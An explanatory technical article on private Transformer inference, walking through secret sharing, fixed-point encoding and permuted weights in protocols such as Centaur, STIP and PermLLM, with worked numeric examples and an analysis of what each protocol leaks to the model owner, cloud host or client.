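# Private Transformer inference between a model owner and a cloud host using secret sharing and permuted weights

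## The three parties, secret shares and permutations

Private Transformer inference means running a trained Transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that only the owner of a text can read it and only the owner of the model can copy the model. Most methods use secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing them to one another. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2022 to 2025 and names banking and healthcare as fields that could use it.

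Companies ordinarily offer a model either by running it in a public cloud or by installing it on the user's device. In the cloud, the company can read the user's text. On the device, the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are held in memory, where an attacker could extract them. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both risks and cites Samsung, which banned online chatbots after a leak of sensitive code.

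*CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol, Centaur, that protects the user's text by splitting it into random-looking shares and protects the model's weights by shuffling their order. Both operations are simple enough to do by hand on small numbers.

### Who holds what

Suppose a hospital wants to sort its discharge letters by diagnosis. A software company has trained a Transformer that does this well, and the weights are the company's main asset. The company has no data centre, so it rents machines from a cloud provider. The hospital is not allowed to show the letters to either firm, and the company does not want the hospital or the cloud provider to get the weights.

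The company is the *model owner*, which Luo and colleagues label P0 and call the model developer. The cloud provider is the *cloud host*, P1, and the hospital is the *client*, P2. The client wants to hide its text and the answer from the other two parties. The owner wants to hide its weights from the client and the cloud host. The cloud host supplies computing power and has no secret of its own.

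Before any query arrives, the owner reorders the entries of its weight matrices with secret permutations, then sends the shuffled matrices to the host and one of the permutations to the client. For each query, the client splits its text into two shares and sends one to the owner and one to the host. The owner and host then run the model together, each computing on its own share and exchanging messages at certain steps. Each ends with a share of the answer, still in shuffled order, and sends it to the client. The client adds the two shares and puts the entries back in order.

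The separation of owner from host has a practical origin. In *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023) describe two services they had built: a chatbot for campus security, with a few hundred users, and an assistant for car cabins, which had to reach hundreds of thousands. They could afford to develop the models but not to serve them at scale over long periods, so they rented cloud machines. They note that OpenAI likewise served ChatGPT from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

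Luo and colleagues adopt this three-party setting but give the owner a larger role. In the protocol of Yuan and colleagues, the owner shuffles the weights once, and the host then answers queries alone. In Centaur, the owner is one of the two computing servers and takes part in every query. Luo and colleagues assume that the owner and host both have "ample resources", which may not be true of an owner who turned to the cloud for lack of computing power.

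The client does less work. It splits its text, reassembles the answer, and supplies random numbers that the two servers use up during the computation.

### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose the client's secret is the number 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. The client draws a random number between 0 and 99, say 62, and sends it to the owner. It then computes 7 − 62 = −55, adds 100 to get 45, and sends 45 to the host. The two shares add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Adding the shares to recover the secret is called *reconstructing* it.

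Neither party can learn anything about the secret from its own share alone. The owner's 62 was drawn independently of the secret, 7. If the secret had been 8, the owner would still hold 62 and the host would hold 46; if it had been 90, the host would hold 28. For the owner, every secret from 0 to 99 therefore remains exactly as likely as it was before. The host learns nothing either, because the draw was equally likely to give any of the hundred values, so the host's share is equally likely to be any of them, whatever the secret. Extra computing power does not help, since a single share contains no information about the secret.

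The client needs a new random number for every secret. If it used 62 again to hide 9, the host would receive 45 and then 47 and could tell that the second secret was larger by 2. *FuseFSS* (2026), a protocol for private language-model inference, rules out reusing random masks because of the same kind of leak.

The useful property of such shares is that owner and host can compute on them without talking to each other. Let the client share a second number, 5, as 81 for the owner and 24 for the host. To add 7 and 5, each party adds the shares it has:

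| | Model owner | Cloud host | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Shares of 5 | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| Shares of 7 + 5 | 43 | 69 | 12 |
| Shares of 3 × 7 | 86 | 35 | 21 |
| Shares of 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 | 48 | 83 | 31 |

Multiplication by a number that both parties know works the same way. Each multiplies its own share by 3, and the products 86 and 35 are shares of 21. Only one party adds a known constant to its share, since otherwise the total would include it twice. Together these rules cover any weighted sum with known weights, such as the last row of the table. A matrix multiplication consists of many weighted sums, so owner and host can multiply a shared matrix by a known matrix without sending any messages.

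Multiplying two *secret* numbers is harder. In shares, 7 × 5 becomes (62 + 45) × (81 + 24), which includes the terms 62 × 24 and 45 × 81. No party holds both factors of either term, so the servers have to exchange messages and use up *Beaver triples*, which are random shared values. In Centaur, the client prepares these triples in advance.

Real systems use a far larger modulus than 100. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) secret-shares the structure of a candidate drug, where Centaur secret-shares a text. It computes modulo 2⁶⁴, which a 64-bit processor does automatically by dropping any part of a sum or product that doesn't fit in its 64 bits.

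### Decimals as integers

Shares are whole numbers, but a neural network computes with values such as 0.1 or −1.5. The standard remedy is *fixed-point encoding*, which multiplies each value by a fixed power of two and rounds the result to the nearest integer, which can then be shared. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes the practice as universal in multi-party computation. CrypTen, the software framework on which Luo and colleagues built Centaur, also uses it. Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues developed CrypTen at Facebook AI Research (*CRYPTEN*, 2021).

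Pentyala and colleagues use 16 binary digits after the point, so the multiplier is 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The value 1.5 becomes exactly 98,304, but 0.1 becomes 6,553.6, which rounds to 6,554 and decodes to about 0.100006. Encoding can therefore introduce small rounding errors.

Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range. Modulo 100, the integers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1, so −7 becomes 93. Addition then works without special cases. For example, −7 + 12 becomes 93 + 12 = 105, which is 5 modulo 100.

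Multiplication needs one more step. The encoded value of 1.5 times itself is 9,663,676,416, which is 2.25 multiplied by 65,536 twice. The parties must divide by 65,536 once to return to the proper scale, where 2.25 is 147,456. They can do this on their shares without exchanging messages, but the result may be off in its last binary digit. Occasionally it is badly wrong, because the division does not account for the sum of the two shares wrapping around the modulus. *Supplemental Material for CRYPTEN*, by Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, gives the probability of this larger error for two parties as the size of the encoded number divided by the modulus. For the product above and a modulus of 2⁶⁴, that is roughly one in two billion.

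### Shuffling with a matrix

The weights get a different kind of protection. A *permutation matrix*, written π, is a square matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Its transpose πᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. For example:

```
      0 1 0             0 0 1              1 0 0
π  =  0 0 1       πᵀ =  1 0 0       ππᵀ =  0 1 0
      1 0 0             0 1 0              0 0 1
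```

Multiplying the row (5, 8, 2) by π gives (2, 5, 8), the same values in a different order. The 1 in the first row and second column of π moves the first entry to second place, and the other two 1s move the remaining entries. Multiplying (2, 5, 8) by πᵀ restores (5, 8, 2). The transpose reverses every permutation matrix in this way because ππᵀ is always the identity matrix I, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

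When a matrix has several rows, multiplying by π on the right reorders the columns, and multiplying on the left reorders the rows. In a Transformer, the rows of the data represent successive pieces of the text and the columns represent the numerical features of each piece, so a permutation can shuffle either the text order or the features.

Three items can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and n items in n! (n factorial) ways. A text of ten pieces has 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which a computer can try in moments. Yuan and colleagues therefore rejected shuffling the text order to protect short inputs and instead shuffled the features, of which there are many more. Luo and colleagues tested Centaur on GPT-2 Large, a text-generating model from OpenAI with 1,280 features. Those features have 1280! orders, or about 2¹¹³⁷², which has more than three thousand digits.

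That figure measures only the difficulty of blind guessing. A share of 7 is a random number, but a shuffled row still shows all its original values. Anyone who sees both (5, 8, 2) and (2, 5, 8) can work out the permutation without guessing. Yuan and colleagues note that, with full-sized data, a host that obtains one original matrix and its shuffled version can recover π by matching the columns, unless some columns are identical. The secrecy of a permutation therefore depends on what else the other party has seen, unlike the secrecy of a single share.

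Shuffling takes little computation and introduces no rounding, because it only moves numbers around in memory. A party that holds a shuffled weight matrix can also multiply with it directly, as with any known matrix.

### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer turns text into a table of numbers and passes that table through a stack of similar layers. Luo and colleagues divide the model into an embedding layer, the Transformer layers, and an output layer, which they call the adaptation layer.

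Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The *embedding* layer multiplies these rows by a weight matrix W_E, which replaces each one with a row of d learned numbers. Ordinary software would look up the right row of W_E directly. Here neither the owner nor the host knows which row to look up, but they can carry out the multiplication on shares. The model also adds information about each token's position. For a text of n tokens, the result is a table with n rows and d columns. The numbers in this table, and in the tables that later layers produce from it, are the model's *activations*. The tables passed from layer to layer are also called *hidden states*.

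Each Transformer layer then does two things. *Attention* lets every token take in information from other tokens. In the sentence "the patient denies chest pain", the row for "pain" should change because of "denies". The layer multiplies the hidden state by three weight matrices to give each token a query, a key and a value. To score one token against another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key entry by entry and adds up the products. The *softmax* function converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new row is the weighted average of all the values, multiplied by one more weight matrix. Models run several attentions side by side, called heads, each of width d_h. Text generators also add a mask M to the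 scores, which stops a token from using information from later tokens.

The *feed-forward layer* works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's row by a weight matrix that usually widens it from d to k numbers, applies the GELU function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the row back to d numbers. GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. For example, it turns 1 into about 0.84 and −1 into about −0.16.

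After both attention and the feed-forward layer, the original Transformer adds the step's input to its output and applies *layer normalisation*, or LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts each row's mean from its entries, divides them by the row's standard deviation, then multiplies them by learned numbers γ and adds learned numbers β. Some later models apply LayerNorm elsewhere in the layer, but the operation is the same.

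The *output layer* converts the last hidden state into whatever the task requires. For the hospital's letters, this output is a score for each diagnosis. For a text generator, the output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model runs again for each new token of its reply.

For private inference the decisive question about each step is whether it is linear, which is to say whether it only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed ones. The steps of one pass sort as follows, with X for the one-hot input, X_E for the embedded text and B for constants that the model adds:

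| Step | Computation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | X W_E | linear |
| Queries, keys, values | Q = X_E W_Qᵀ, K = X_E W_Kᵀ, V = X_E W_Vᵀ | linear |
| Attention scores | QKᵀ / √d_h + M | product of two secrets |
| Softmax | exponentials and a division | nonlinear |
| Average of the values | softmax weights times V | product of two secrets |
| Attention output | multiplication by W_Oᵀ, plus B_O | linear |
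| LayerNorm | mean, square root and a division | nonlinear |
| Feed-forward, widening | multiplication by W₁ᵀ, plus B₁ | linear |
| GELU | a curve applied to each number | nonlinear |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | multiplication by W₂ᵀ, plus B₂ | linear |
| Output layer | multiplication by weights | linear, in some models with a nonlinear step between |

Li and colleagues count the two matrix products inside attention as linear steps because they consist only of additions and multiplications. When computed on shares, however, these products differ from the other linear steps. Q, K and V all derive from the client's text, so both factors in each product are secret, and the servers must exchange messages to multiply them.

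The nonlinear steps are the main obstacle because a party with only one share cannot tell even whether the secret is positive. For example, suppose the shares add up to the secret modulo 100 and the owner holds 62. If the host holds 45, the secret is 7. If the host holds 31, the secret is 93, which represents −7. The owner cannot distinguish these cases from its own share. Functions such as GELU and softmax treat positive and negative inputs quite differently, so the owner and host cannot compute them by applying them to each share separately.

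### Semi-honest and non-colluding

Luo and colleagues assume that all three parties are *semi-honest*, meaning that each follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A semi-honest host may store every number that passes through its machines and run any analysis on them, with no time limit. The assumption rules out active cheating, such as sending false numbers to see how the other side responds. Protocols that withstand active cheating exist, but Pentyala and colleagues note that they need additional checks and more resources.

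A cloud host could cheat simply by registering as a client under a false name and obtaining the permutation that the owner gives to clients. Yuan and colleagues discuss this case for their own protocol and place it outside the semi-honest assumption.

Luo and colleagues also assume that certain parties are *non-colluding*, meaning that they do not pool what they hold. The owner and the host must not collude against the client, because the client's text is the sum of their two shares. The host and the client must not collude against the owner, because the client has a permutation that the host lacks. The protocol does not need to rule out collusion between the owner and the client, because the host has nothing to hide from them.

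The assumption that two servers do not collude is common in this literature. *FuseFSS* makes it, with a client distributing the shares and at most one semi-honest server trying to learn the secret. Pentyala and colleagues suggest that two independent cloud providers could run the servers, or the model owner and an independent organisation. In Centaur, the model owner is one of the two parties, so the client must trust that the model owner, which has an interest in the client's data, will not ask its own cloud supplier for the other share.

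Yuan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the owner's weights are proprietary, so it will not share its secrets with the cloud. This gives the owner a reason not to hand its permutations to the host, but it doesn't discourage the owner from asking the host for the client's data, which would reveal nothing of the owner's own. The safeguards against that are the host's reputation and its contracts. When the owner and host are the same firm, they are not separate parties at all. Yuan and colleagues conceded in their 2023 version that the setting is a poor fit for cloud providers that build their own models, and gave Google's Gemini as the example.

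## What secret sharing and permutation each fail to do alone

Researchers have built protocols that protect both the text and the weights with secret sharing alone, but these are slow. Other protocols only permute the text and weights, and they leak information.

### Functions that are expensive on shares

*Fully cryptographic inference* runs every layer on shares or encrypted numbers, so no party sees an activation. Luo and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the model owner and the client are the two computing parties and split both the weights and the text into shares. Multiplying by a weight then involves two secret values, so the parties must exchange messages. One exchange is enough for a whole matrix product, but the nonlinear functions need many more.

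Parties that hold shares can only add and multiply, so they have to build every other function from sums and products. For the exponentials in softmax, CrypTen uses an approximation of this form:

e^x ≈ (1 + x/256)^256

This takes eight squarings and gives 2.713 at x = 1, where the true value is 2.718. Each squaring needs an exchange of messages and can't start until the previous one has finished. The division in softmax takes another chain of multiplications. Protocols that approximate GELU piece by piece also need comparisons to determine, in shares, which piece applies. A comparison is itself a long computation, because the sign of a shared number depends on carries through all its binary digits.

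*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted these exchanges for Puma, a 2023 secret-sharing protocol for Transformers. GELU took about 200 rounds of messages, LayerNorm about 190, and a single Transformer layer between 1,000 and 1,500, depending on its size. With so many rounds, network delay dominates the running time. LayerNorm on 1,000 numbers took Puma 0.02 seconds when the parties ran on one machine and 0.67 seconds over a simulated link with a 20-millisecond round trip. The operation sends little data, so nearly all of the added time is spent waiting for messages to arrive.

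Softmax also requires many exponentials, one for each attention score. BERT-base, a small text-analysis model from Google, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a text of 128 tokens produces 128 × 128 × 144 scores, or about 2.4 million.

Luo and colleagues report that one BERT-base inference under CrypTen took 881 seconds over a 200-megabit-per-second connection with a 40-millisecond delay, and that 865 of those seconds were spent transmitting 66 gigabytes of intermediate data. These figures are not quite consistent, because sending 66 gigabytes at that speed would take 2,640 seconds, or 1,320 if both sides sent half of it at the same time. The general picture is still credible, since softmax and GELU accounted for 90 of 94 gigabytes in their separate measurements of Puma on the same model.

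### Replacing the functions with quadratics

One way to avoid the expensive functions is to change the model. MPCFormer, a 2023 protocol by Dacheng Li and colleagues, replaces both GELU and softmax with formulas that use squares:

| Function | Replacement |
|---|---|
| GELU(x) | 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 |
| Softmax: e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all e^(xⱼ) | (xᵢ + c)² divided by the sum of all (xⱼ + c)², for a constant c |

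The parties can compute a square with one multiplication. The division in softmax remains, but the exponentials and the comparisons disappear.

The replacements are crude approximations. At 1 the quadratic gives 0.875, close to GELU's 0.84, but it gives 0.375 at −1, where GELU gives −0.16, and 0.875 at −3, where GELU is almost zero. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Its replacement, with c = 5, gives 0.45, 0.33 and 0.23, which spreads attention much more evenly. A very negative score can even get a large weight, because (−15 + 5)² is as large as (5 + 5)².

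A model trained with the original functions therefore needs retraining before it works with the new ones. The owner does this by distillation, training the altered model to imitate the original. Even after distillation, Luo and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy, which was severe for GPT-2.

SecFormer, a 2024 protocol from some of the same researchers as Centaur, makes a smaller change. It replaces softmax with a quadratic formula but keeps GELU, which it computes with a more efficient protocol. A table caption in the Centaur paper lists GELU as the function replaced, but the paper's text and timings both indicate that it was softmax.

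### Running the whole model on shuffled numbers

Shuffling avoids the messages and the retraining. The host receives shuffled weights and shuffled data, and runs the model as it would any other.

This works because of *permutation equivariance*, which means that shuffling a function's input shuffles its output in the same way and changes nothing else. GELU is equivariant because it treats each number separately. LayerNorm is equivariant if the owner also shuffles the learned numbers γ and β to match, because a row's mean and standard deviation do not depend on the order of its entries.

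*Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023; published at CVPR 2024) proves the property for whole Transformers. One of its theorems covers token order. If P is a permutation matrix and Z is the embedded text, a Transformer encoder, which has no mask, maps PZ to P times its output for Z, with no change to the weights.

Another theorem concerns the order of the features, and here the weights must change too. For a square weight matrix W, the owner substitutes PᵀWP. A linear layer that normally computes ZWᵀ then computes

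ZP (PᵀWP)ᵀ = Z PPᵀ WᵀP = ZWᵀP

because PPᵀ is the identity. The output is the normal output with its features shuffled by P, which is exactly the form that the next layer expects. Matrices that are not square need a similar correction.

Xu and colleagues tested this on trained models. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 48.55 on a standard text collection, with or without the shuffling of features. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) When they fed ordinary input to the shuffled GPT-2, perplexity rose to on the order of ten million, about what an untrained model would produce. A shuffled classifier of film reviews, given ordinary input, was right half the time, no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues compare the shuffle to an encryption key but concede that it is less secure than homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers.

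### How STIP works

STIP, the protocol of Yuan and colleagues, applies this idea to a model owner, a cloud host and a client. It shuffles features but leaves the tokens in order. Yuan and colleagues chose this because there are few possible token orders and because a text generator's mask would reveal the shuffle. The mask lets the first token use one token, the second token two, and so on. If the owner shuffled the tokens, the host would need a mask shuffled to match, and could then find each token's true position by counting the permitted entries in that token's row of the mask.

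The owner draws a permutation π for the model's input and π_c for its output. For each layer it draws three more, ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃, which it shows to nobody. Yuan and colleagues write a linear layer as xW, without the transpose, and in that notation the host receives:

| Weights | Shuffled form |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys | πᵀW_Qρ₁ and πᵀW_Kρ₁ |
| Values | πᵀW_Vρ₂ |
| Attention output | ρ₂ᵀW_Oπ |
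| Feed-forward, widening | πᵀW₁ρ₃ |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | ρ₃ᵀW₂π |
| LayerNorm | γπ and βπ |
| Output layer | πᵀW_cπ_c |

The owner gives π and π_c to its registered clients. For each query, the client embeds the text on its own device as a table x and sends xπ to the host. The host first computes xπ · πᵀW_Qρ₁. The π and πᵀ cancel, leaving the ordinary queries with their features in the order ρ₁. At each later step, the left-hand permutation in a weight matrix likewise removes the shuffle left by the step before. At the end the host holds the model's true output shuffled by π_c, and the client restores the order. To generate a longer text, the client picks the next token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

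The formulas assume that attention has a single head. *TokenMark* (2024), a paper on watermarking Transformers, points out that with several heads, a permutation may reorder features within a head or exchange whole heads. It may not move a feature from one head to another, because each head adds up products over its own features only. In STIP, this restriction applies to ρ₁ and ρ₂. For BERT-base, which has 12 heads of 64 features, it reduces the number of possible orders from 768! (about 2⁶²⁵⁹) to 12! × (64!)¹² (about 2³⁵⁸¹), which is still far too many to guess.

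In a three-month deployment of STIP on a commercial chatbot with 70 billion parameters, Yuan and colleagues measured only 12 percent more delay than without protection.

### What STIP gives away

STIP requires the client to hold the embedding table, which is part of the model the owner wants to protect. The host cannot do the embedding instead, because its input would be one-hot rows, and permuting such a row only moves its single 1. The 1 would land in the same position each time the same token occurred, so the host could identify tokens by counting frequencies, as in breaking a simple letter-substitution cipher.

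Yuan and colleagues argue that the embedding table is not sensitive because it is not useful on its own, and they say that OpenAI has released its own table. But the software they cite, tiktoken, is a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and contains no learned embeddings. The table can also be a large part of a model. GPT-2's smallest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 features, so its table holds 38.6 million of the model's 124 million parameters. Zheng and colleagues, who keep the table secret in PermLLM, note that others could use it to fine-tune their own language models. They also note that language models typically reuse the table as the output layer. In that case, STIP's client would hold the last layer as well as the first.

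A more serious leak concerns the client's text. To score tokens against each other, the host multiplies the shuffled queries by the transpose of the shuffled keys:

(Qρ₁)(Kρ₁)ᵀ = Q ρ₁ρ₁ᵀ Kᵀ = QKᵀ

The permutation cancels and the host holds the model's true attention scores, because each score is a sum and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For example, the query (1, 2, 3) and the key (4, 0, 1) have the score 4 + 0 + 3 = 7. Shuffling both in the same way, to (3, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 0), gives 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

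This cancellation makes STIP's answers correct, because softmax must be applied to the true scores. But it also gives the host an unshuffled table of how strongly every token relates to every other, for each head in each layer. Luo and colleagues recovered the complete text from such scores in BERT-large with an attack that assumed free access to the model's components.

Yuan and colleagues kept both features in the default design of their 2026 version, presented at the security conference NDSS. The client still embeds the text on its device, and the proof in the appendix contains the same cancellation. The main addition is an optional trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave is meant to stop a host that has obtained a client's access from copying or using the model.

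In this variant, an enclave on the client's device embeds the tokens, so the client no longer sees the embedding table. The enclave also multiplies each token's row by a new random number for each query. A second enclave at the host removes these factors to compute the first layer's softmax and then restores them, so the host does not see that layer's true scores directly.

However, this protection ends at the first LayerNorm after attention. Multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't change the result of LayerNorm, so the random factors vanish at that point, as Yuan and colleagues' proof shows. From the second layer onwards, the host again computes QKᵀ in the open. They also timed a version that uses the enclave in every layer, but on a 70-billion-parameter model it took more than three times as long as the version without enclaves. The variant also requires clients to have suitable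 hardware and to trust its manufacturer, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing timing and memory access.

### Combining the two

Secret sharing works well for sums and products but poorly for nonlinear functions such as GELU. Those functions are easy to compute on permuted values, but the product QKᵀ is difficult. A protocol can therefore keep the data in shares for the products and switch to permuted values for the nonlinear functions.

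Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed this switch for simpler neural networks in *Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation*. Luo and colleagues cite the 2022 journal version. In the 2021 paper, several data sources, such as two hospitals that want to train a joint model, split their data into shares for two servers. A third server supplies Beaver triples and computes the nonlinear functions, using a technique that Zheng, Chen and colleagues call *compute-after-permutation*.

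Suppose the two servers hold shares of the row (7, −7, 5), modulo 100, and want to apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

| Step | Server 0 | Server 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the row | 62, 10, 81 | 45, 83, 24 | 7, −7, 5 |
| Both apply the same secret shuffle | 81, 62, 10 | 24, 45, 83 | 5, 7, −7 |
| Server 2 adds the shares, applies ReLU and splits the result | 30, 91, 44 | 75, 16, 56 | 5, 7, 0 |
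| Both undo the shuffle | 91, 44, 30 | 16, 56, 75 | 7, 0, 5 |

The operation takes one message in each direction, however complicated the function. The third server sees the values 5, 7 and −7 but not their original order. Zheng and colleagues argue that this reveals little, because a row of 20 values has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and because the values have passed through at least one layer of the network. They support this argument with a statistical measure of dependence, not a cryptographic proof. They place the method between provably secure protocols and faster ones that expose activations outright.

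PermLLM, by three of the same researchers, later adapted the idea to language models. Its two computing parties are the model provider and the user, who corresponds to Centaur's client. A third party prepares random numbers in advance and takes no part once the query arrives. The user sees the shuffled activations and computes GELU, softmax and LayerNorm on them.

With this choice, the only person who could try to reconstruct the text from the shuffled activations is the user, who wrote it. The risk falls on the provider, because activations also carry information about the weights. The provider must keep the order of the values secret from the user. One passage of the paper has the user draw the permutation, but the detailed algorithm has the provider draw it, and only that version protects the model.

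The two parties now need a way to shuffle shared values when only one of them may know the shuffle. Let the provider hold the share x₀ and the user x₁. In advance, the third party learns the permutation π from the provider and draws two random rows, r and s. It sends both to the user, and sends π(r) − s to the provider. During the query, the user sends x₁ − r, which looks random to the provider. The provider adds x₀, shuffles the total and adds the number row it received earlier:

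π(x₀ + x₁ − r) + π(r) − s = π(x) − s

The provider sends π(x) − s to the user, who adds s to get the shuffled activations, π(x). The user applies the function, and a second shuffle restores the original order, leaving the result in shares. For functions that work on whole rows, such as softmax, the provider shuffles each row differently and then shuffles the order of the rows. Zheng and colleagues count three rounds of messages for any such function, compared with 190 or more for Puma.

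The user also sees the model's final scores only in shuffled order. Each set of scores is the product of the embedding table and a hidden state, so a user who collected enough of them in order could learn about the table. The user picks the best score from the shuffled list and uses homomorphic encryption to find out which token it stands for. PermLLM gives up some privacy for speed by publishing the LayerNorm weights, which are less than 0.01 percent of the parameters. It also computes shares with ordinary decimals, hiding each value under noise 100 times as large. This is weaker than the perfect secrecy of shares modulo a fixed number.

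PermLLM would suit the hospital and the software company poorly, because the hospital's computers would have to take part in every layer and the company would have to run its side of the model itself instead of using a rented cloud.

Centaur combines STIP's shuffled weights with the 2021 framework's secret sharing and has the cloud host compute the nonlinear functions. The owner and host compute the embedding on shares, so the client does not need a copy of the embedding table. They also compute QKᵀ on shares and shuffle the scores before the host sees them. But the host now sees the shuffled activations, so the client's privacy depends on how well the shuffle hides the text behind them.

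## Permuting the weights and computing the linear layers

In Centaur, the model owner gives the host a permuted copy of the weights before the first query. The host needs this copy to multiply its share of the client's data by the weights. If the owner did this multiplication instead, it would hold both shares and could read the client's text.

### The set-up phase

The owner draws two random permutation matrices for the weights. The matrix π reorders the d features of a hidden state, and π₂ reorders the k numbers inside the feed-forward layer. In BERT-base, d is 768 and k is 3,072. The owner sends π to the client but keeps π₂ to itself. A third permutation, π₁, shuffles attention scores and does not affect any weights.

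Luo and colleagues are inconsistent about who generates the permutations. In their description of the set-up and their security analysis, the owner does. Elsewhere, the client generates permutations along with the Beaver triples. The owner must generate π and π₂, because it has to shuffle the weights before any client sends a query.

In the code for STIP, Yuan and colleagues store each permutation as a list of positions and reorder rows or columns by indexing with it, instead of multiplying by a permutation matrix. Sending the weights takes longer than permuting them. GPT-2 Large has 774 million weights, or about 3 gigabytes at four bytes each.

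The owner would have to send all of this again whenever it drew new permutations, which Yuan and colleagues recommend doing periodically in STIP. They also suggest running several copies of the model, each with different permutations, so that a client who misuses its permutation can endanger only the clients assigned to the same copy. Centaur's owner could do the same, but each copy would need its own full set of permuted weights.

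### Which permutation goes where

PyTorch, the software in which researchers build most Transformers, stores a linear layer's weights W with one row for each output feature and one column for each input feature. It computes Y = XWᵀ. Suppose the input arrives with its features in the order π, and the output should leave in some other order ρ. The owner then shuffles the columns of W by π and the rows by ρ, which gives ρᵀWπ. As in the single-permutation case, π and πᵀ cancel, and the layer computes

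(Xπ)(ρᵀWπ)ᵀ = X ππᵀ Wᵀρ = XWᵀρ

This is the normal output in the order ρ. If the input or output is in its original order, the owner leaves out the permutation on that side.

In a small example with three features, the input and output are both permuted by the same π, which turns (5, 8, 2) into (2, 5, 8).

```
      1 0 2                0 2 1
W  =  0 3 1      πᵀWπ  =   2 1 0
      2 1 0                1 0 3
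```

For the input (5, 8, 2), the original layer gives (9, 26, 18). Its second entry is 0 × 5 + 3 × 8 + 1 × 2 = 26. For the shuffled input (2, 5, 8), the permuted layer gives (18, 9, 26), which is the original output shuffled by π.

Some of Luo and colleagues' formulas fit Y = XWᵀ, while others fit Y = XW, the convention Yuan and colleagues use for STIP. Yuan and colleagues mention that they had to transpose their formulas for use in PyTorch. The table gives every permuted matrix for Y = XWᵀ, next to the form that Luo and colleagues print.

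| Weights | Order of input | Order of output | Correct form | Printed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | vocabulary | π | W_Eπ | the same |
| Queries, keys, values | π | original | W_Qπ, W_Kπ, W_Vπ | the same |
| Attention output | original | π | πᵀW_O | W_Oπ |
| Feed-forward, widening | π | π₂ | π₂ᵀW₁π | the same; π₂W₁π in the appendix |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | π₂ | π | πᵀW₂π₂ | the same; πW₂π₂ in the appendix |
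| BERT's pooling layer | π | π | πᵀW_Pπ | W_Pπ |
| Final output | π | original | W_Cπ | W_C |

The embedding table is an exception to the storage rule. It has one row per token and one column per feature, so the model multiplies by it without a transpose. The host also receives the LayerNorm parameters in permuted form, as γπ and βπ.

### Multiplying without messages

After set-up, the owner and the host both have the same permuted matrix, W′. Let X₀ be the owner's share of some data X and X₁ the host's share, with all arithmetic modulo L. The owner computes X₀W′ᵀ and the host computes X₁W′ᵀ. These are shares of the product, since

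X₀W′ᵀ + X₁W′ᵀ = (X₀ + X₁)W′ᵀ = XW′ᵀ (modulo L)

Neither server has sent anything. The owner has the original matrix but must use the shuffled one, because the two results add up correctly only if both servers multiply by the same matrix.

Giving each server its own copy of a value, so that neither has to send it to the other for a multiplication, is a standard technique. TF Encrypted, a software library for private machine learning, has a data type for such values called *PondPublicTensor*. "Public" here means known to the two servers, and Centaur's client never sees the permuted weights W′.

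Scaling the fixed-point result back down needs no message either.

Fully cryptographic inference cannot use this shortcut. For each product, the servers have to send each other masked versions of their shares of both matrices. In the first version of their paper, from December 2024, Luo and colleagues say that multiplying two n × n matrices takes one round of messages and 256n² bits. That is 64 bits for each of the n² numbers in a matrix, times two matrices, times two directions. For n = 768, one product requires about 19 megabytes of communication.

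Centaur avoids this overhead whenever it multiplies by a weight matrix. But the host sees the value of every weight in those matrices, so the owner has to rely on keeping the order of the weights secret.

### From tokens to queries, keys and values

The client turns its tokens into one-hot rows and splits every entry into shares, including the zeros, because a server that could identify the zeros could also locate the 1.

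These rows are much larger than the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 64-bit shares, the client sends each server 402 kilobytes per token, or about 51 megabytes for a 128-token text.

The owner and host multiply their shares by the permuted embedding table:

X(W_Eπ) = (XW_E)π

The model owner and the cloud host each now have a share of the embedded text, with its features permuted by π. Unlike STIP's client, the client here needs neither the embedding table nor π to prepare its input.

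This requires extra computation because the servers cannot look up a single row of the table and must multiply by the whole table instead. For the smallest GPT-2, each server performs 38.6 million multiplications per token for this step.

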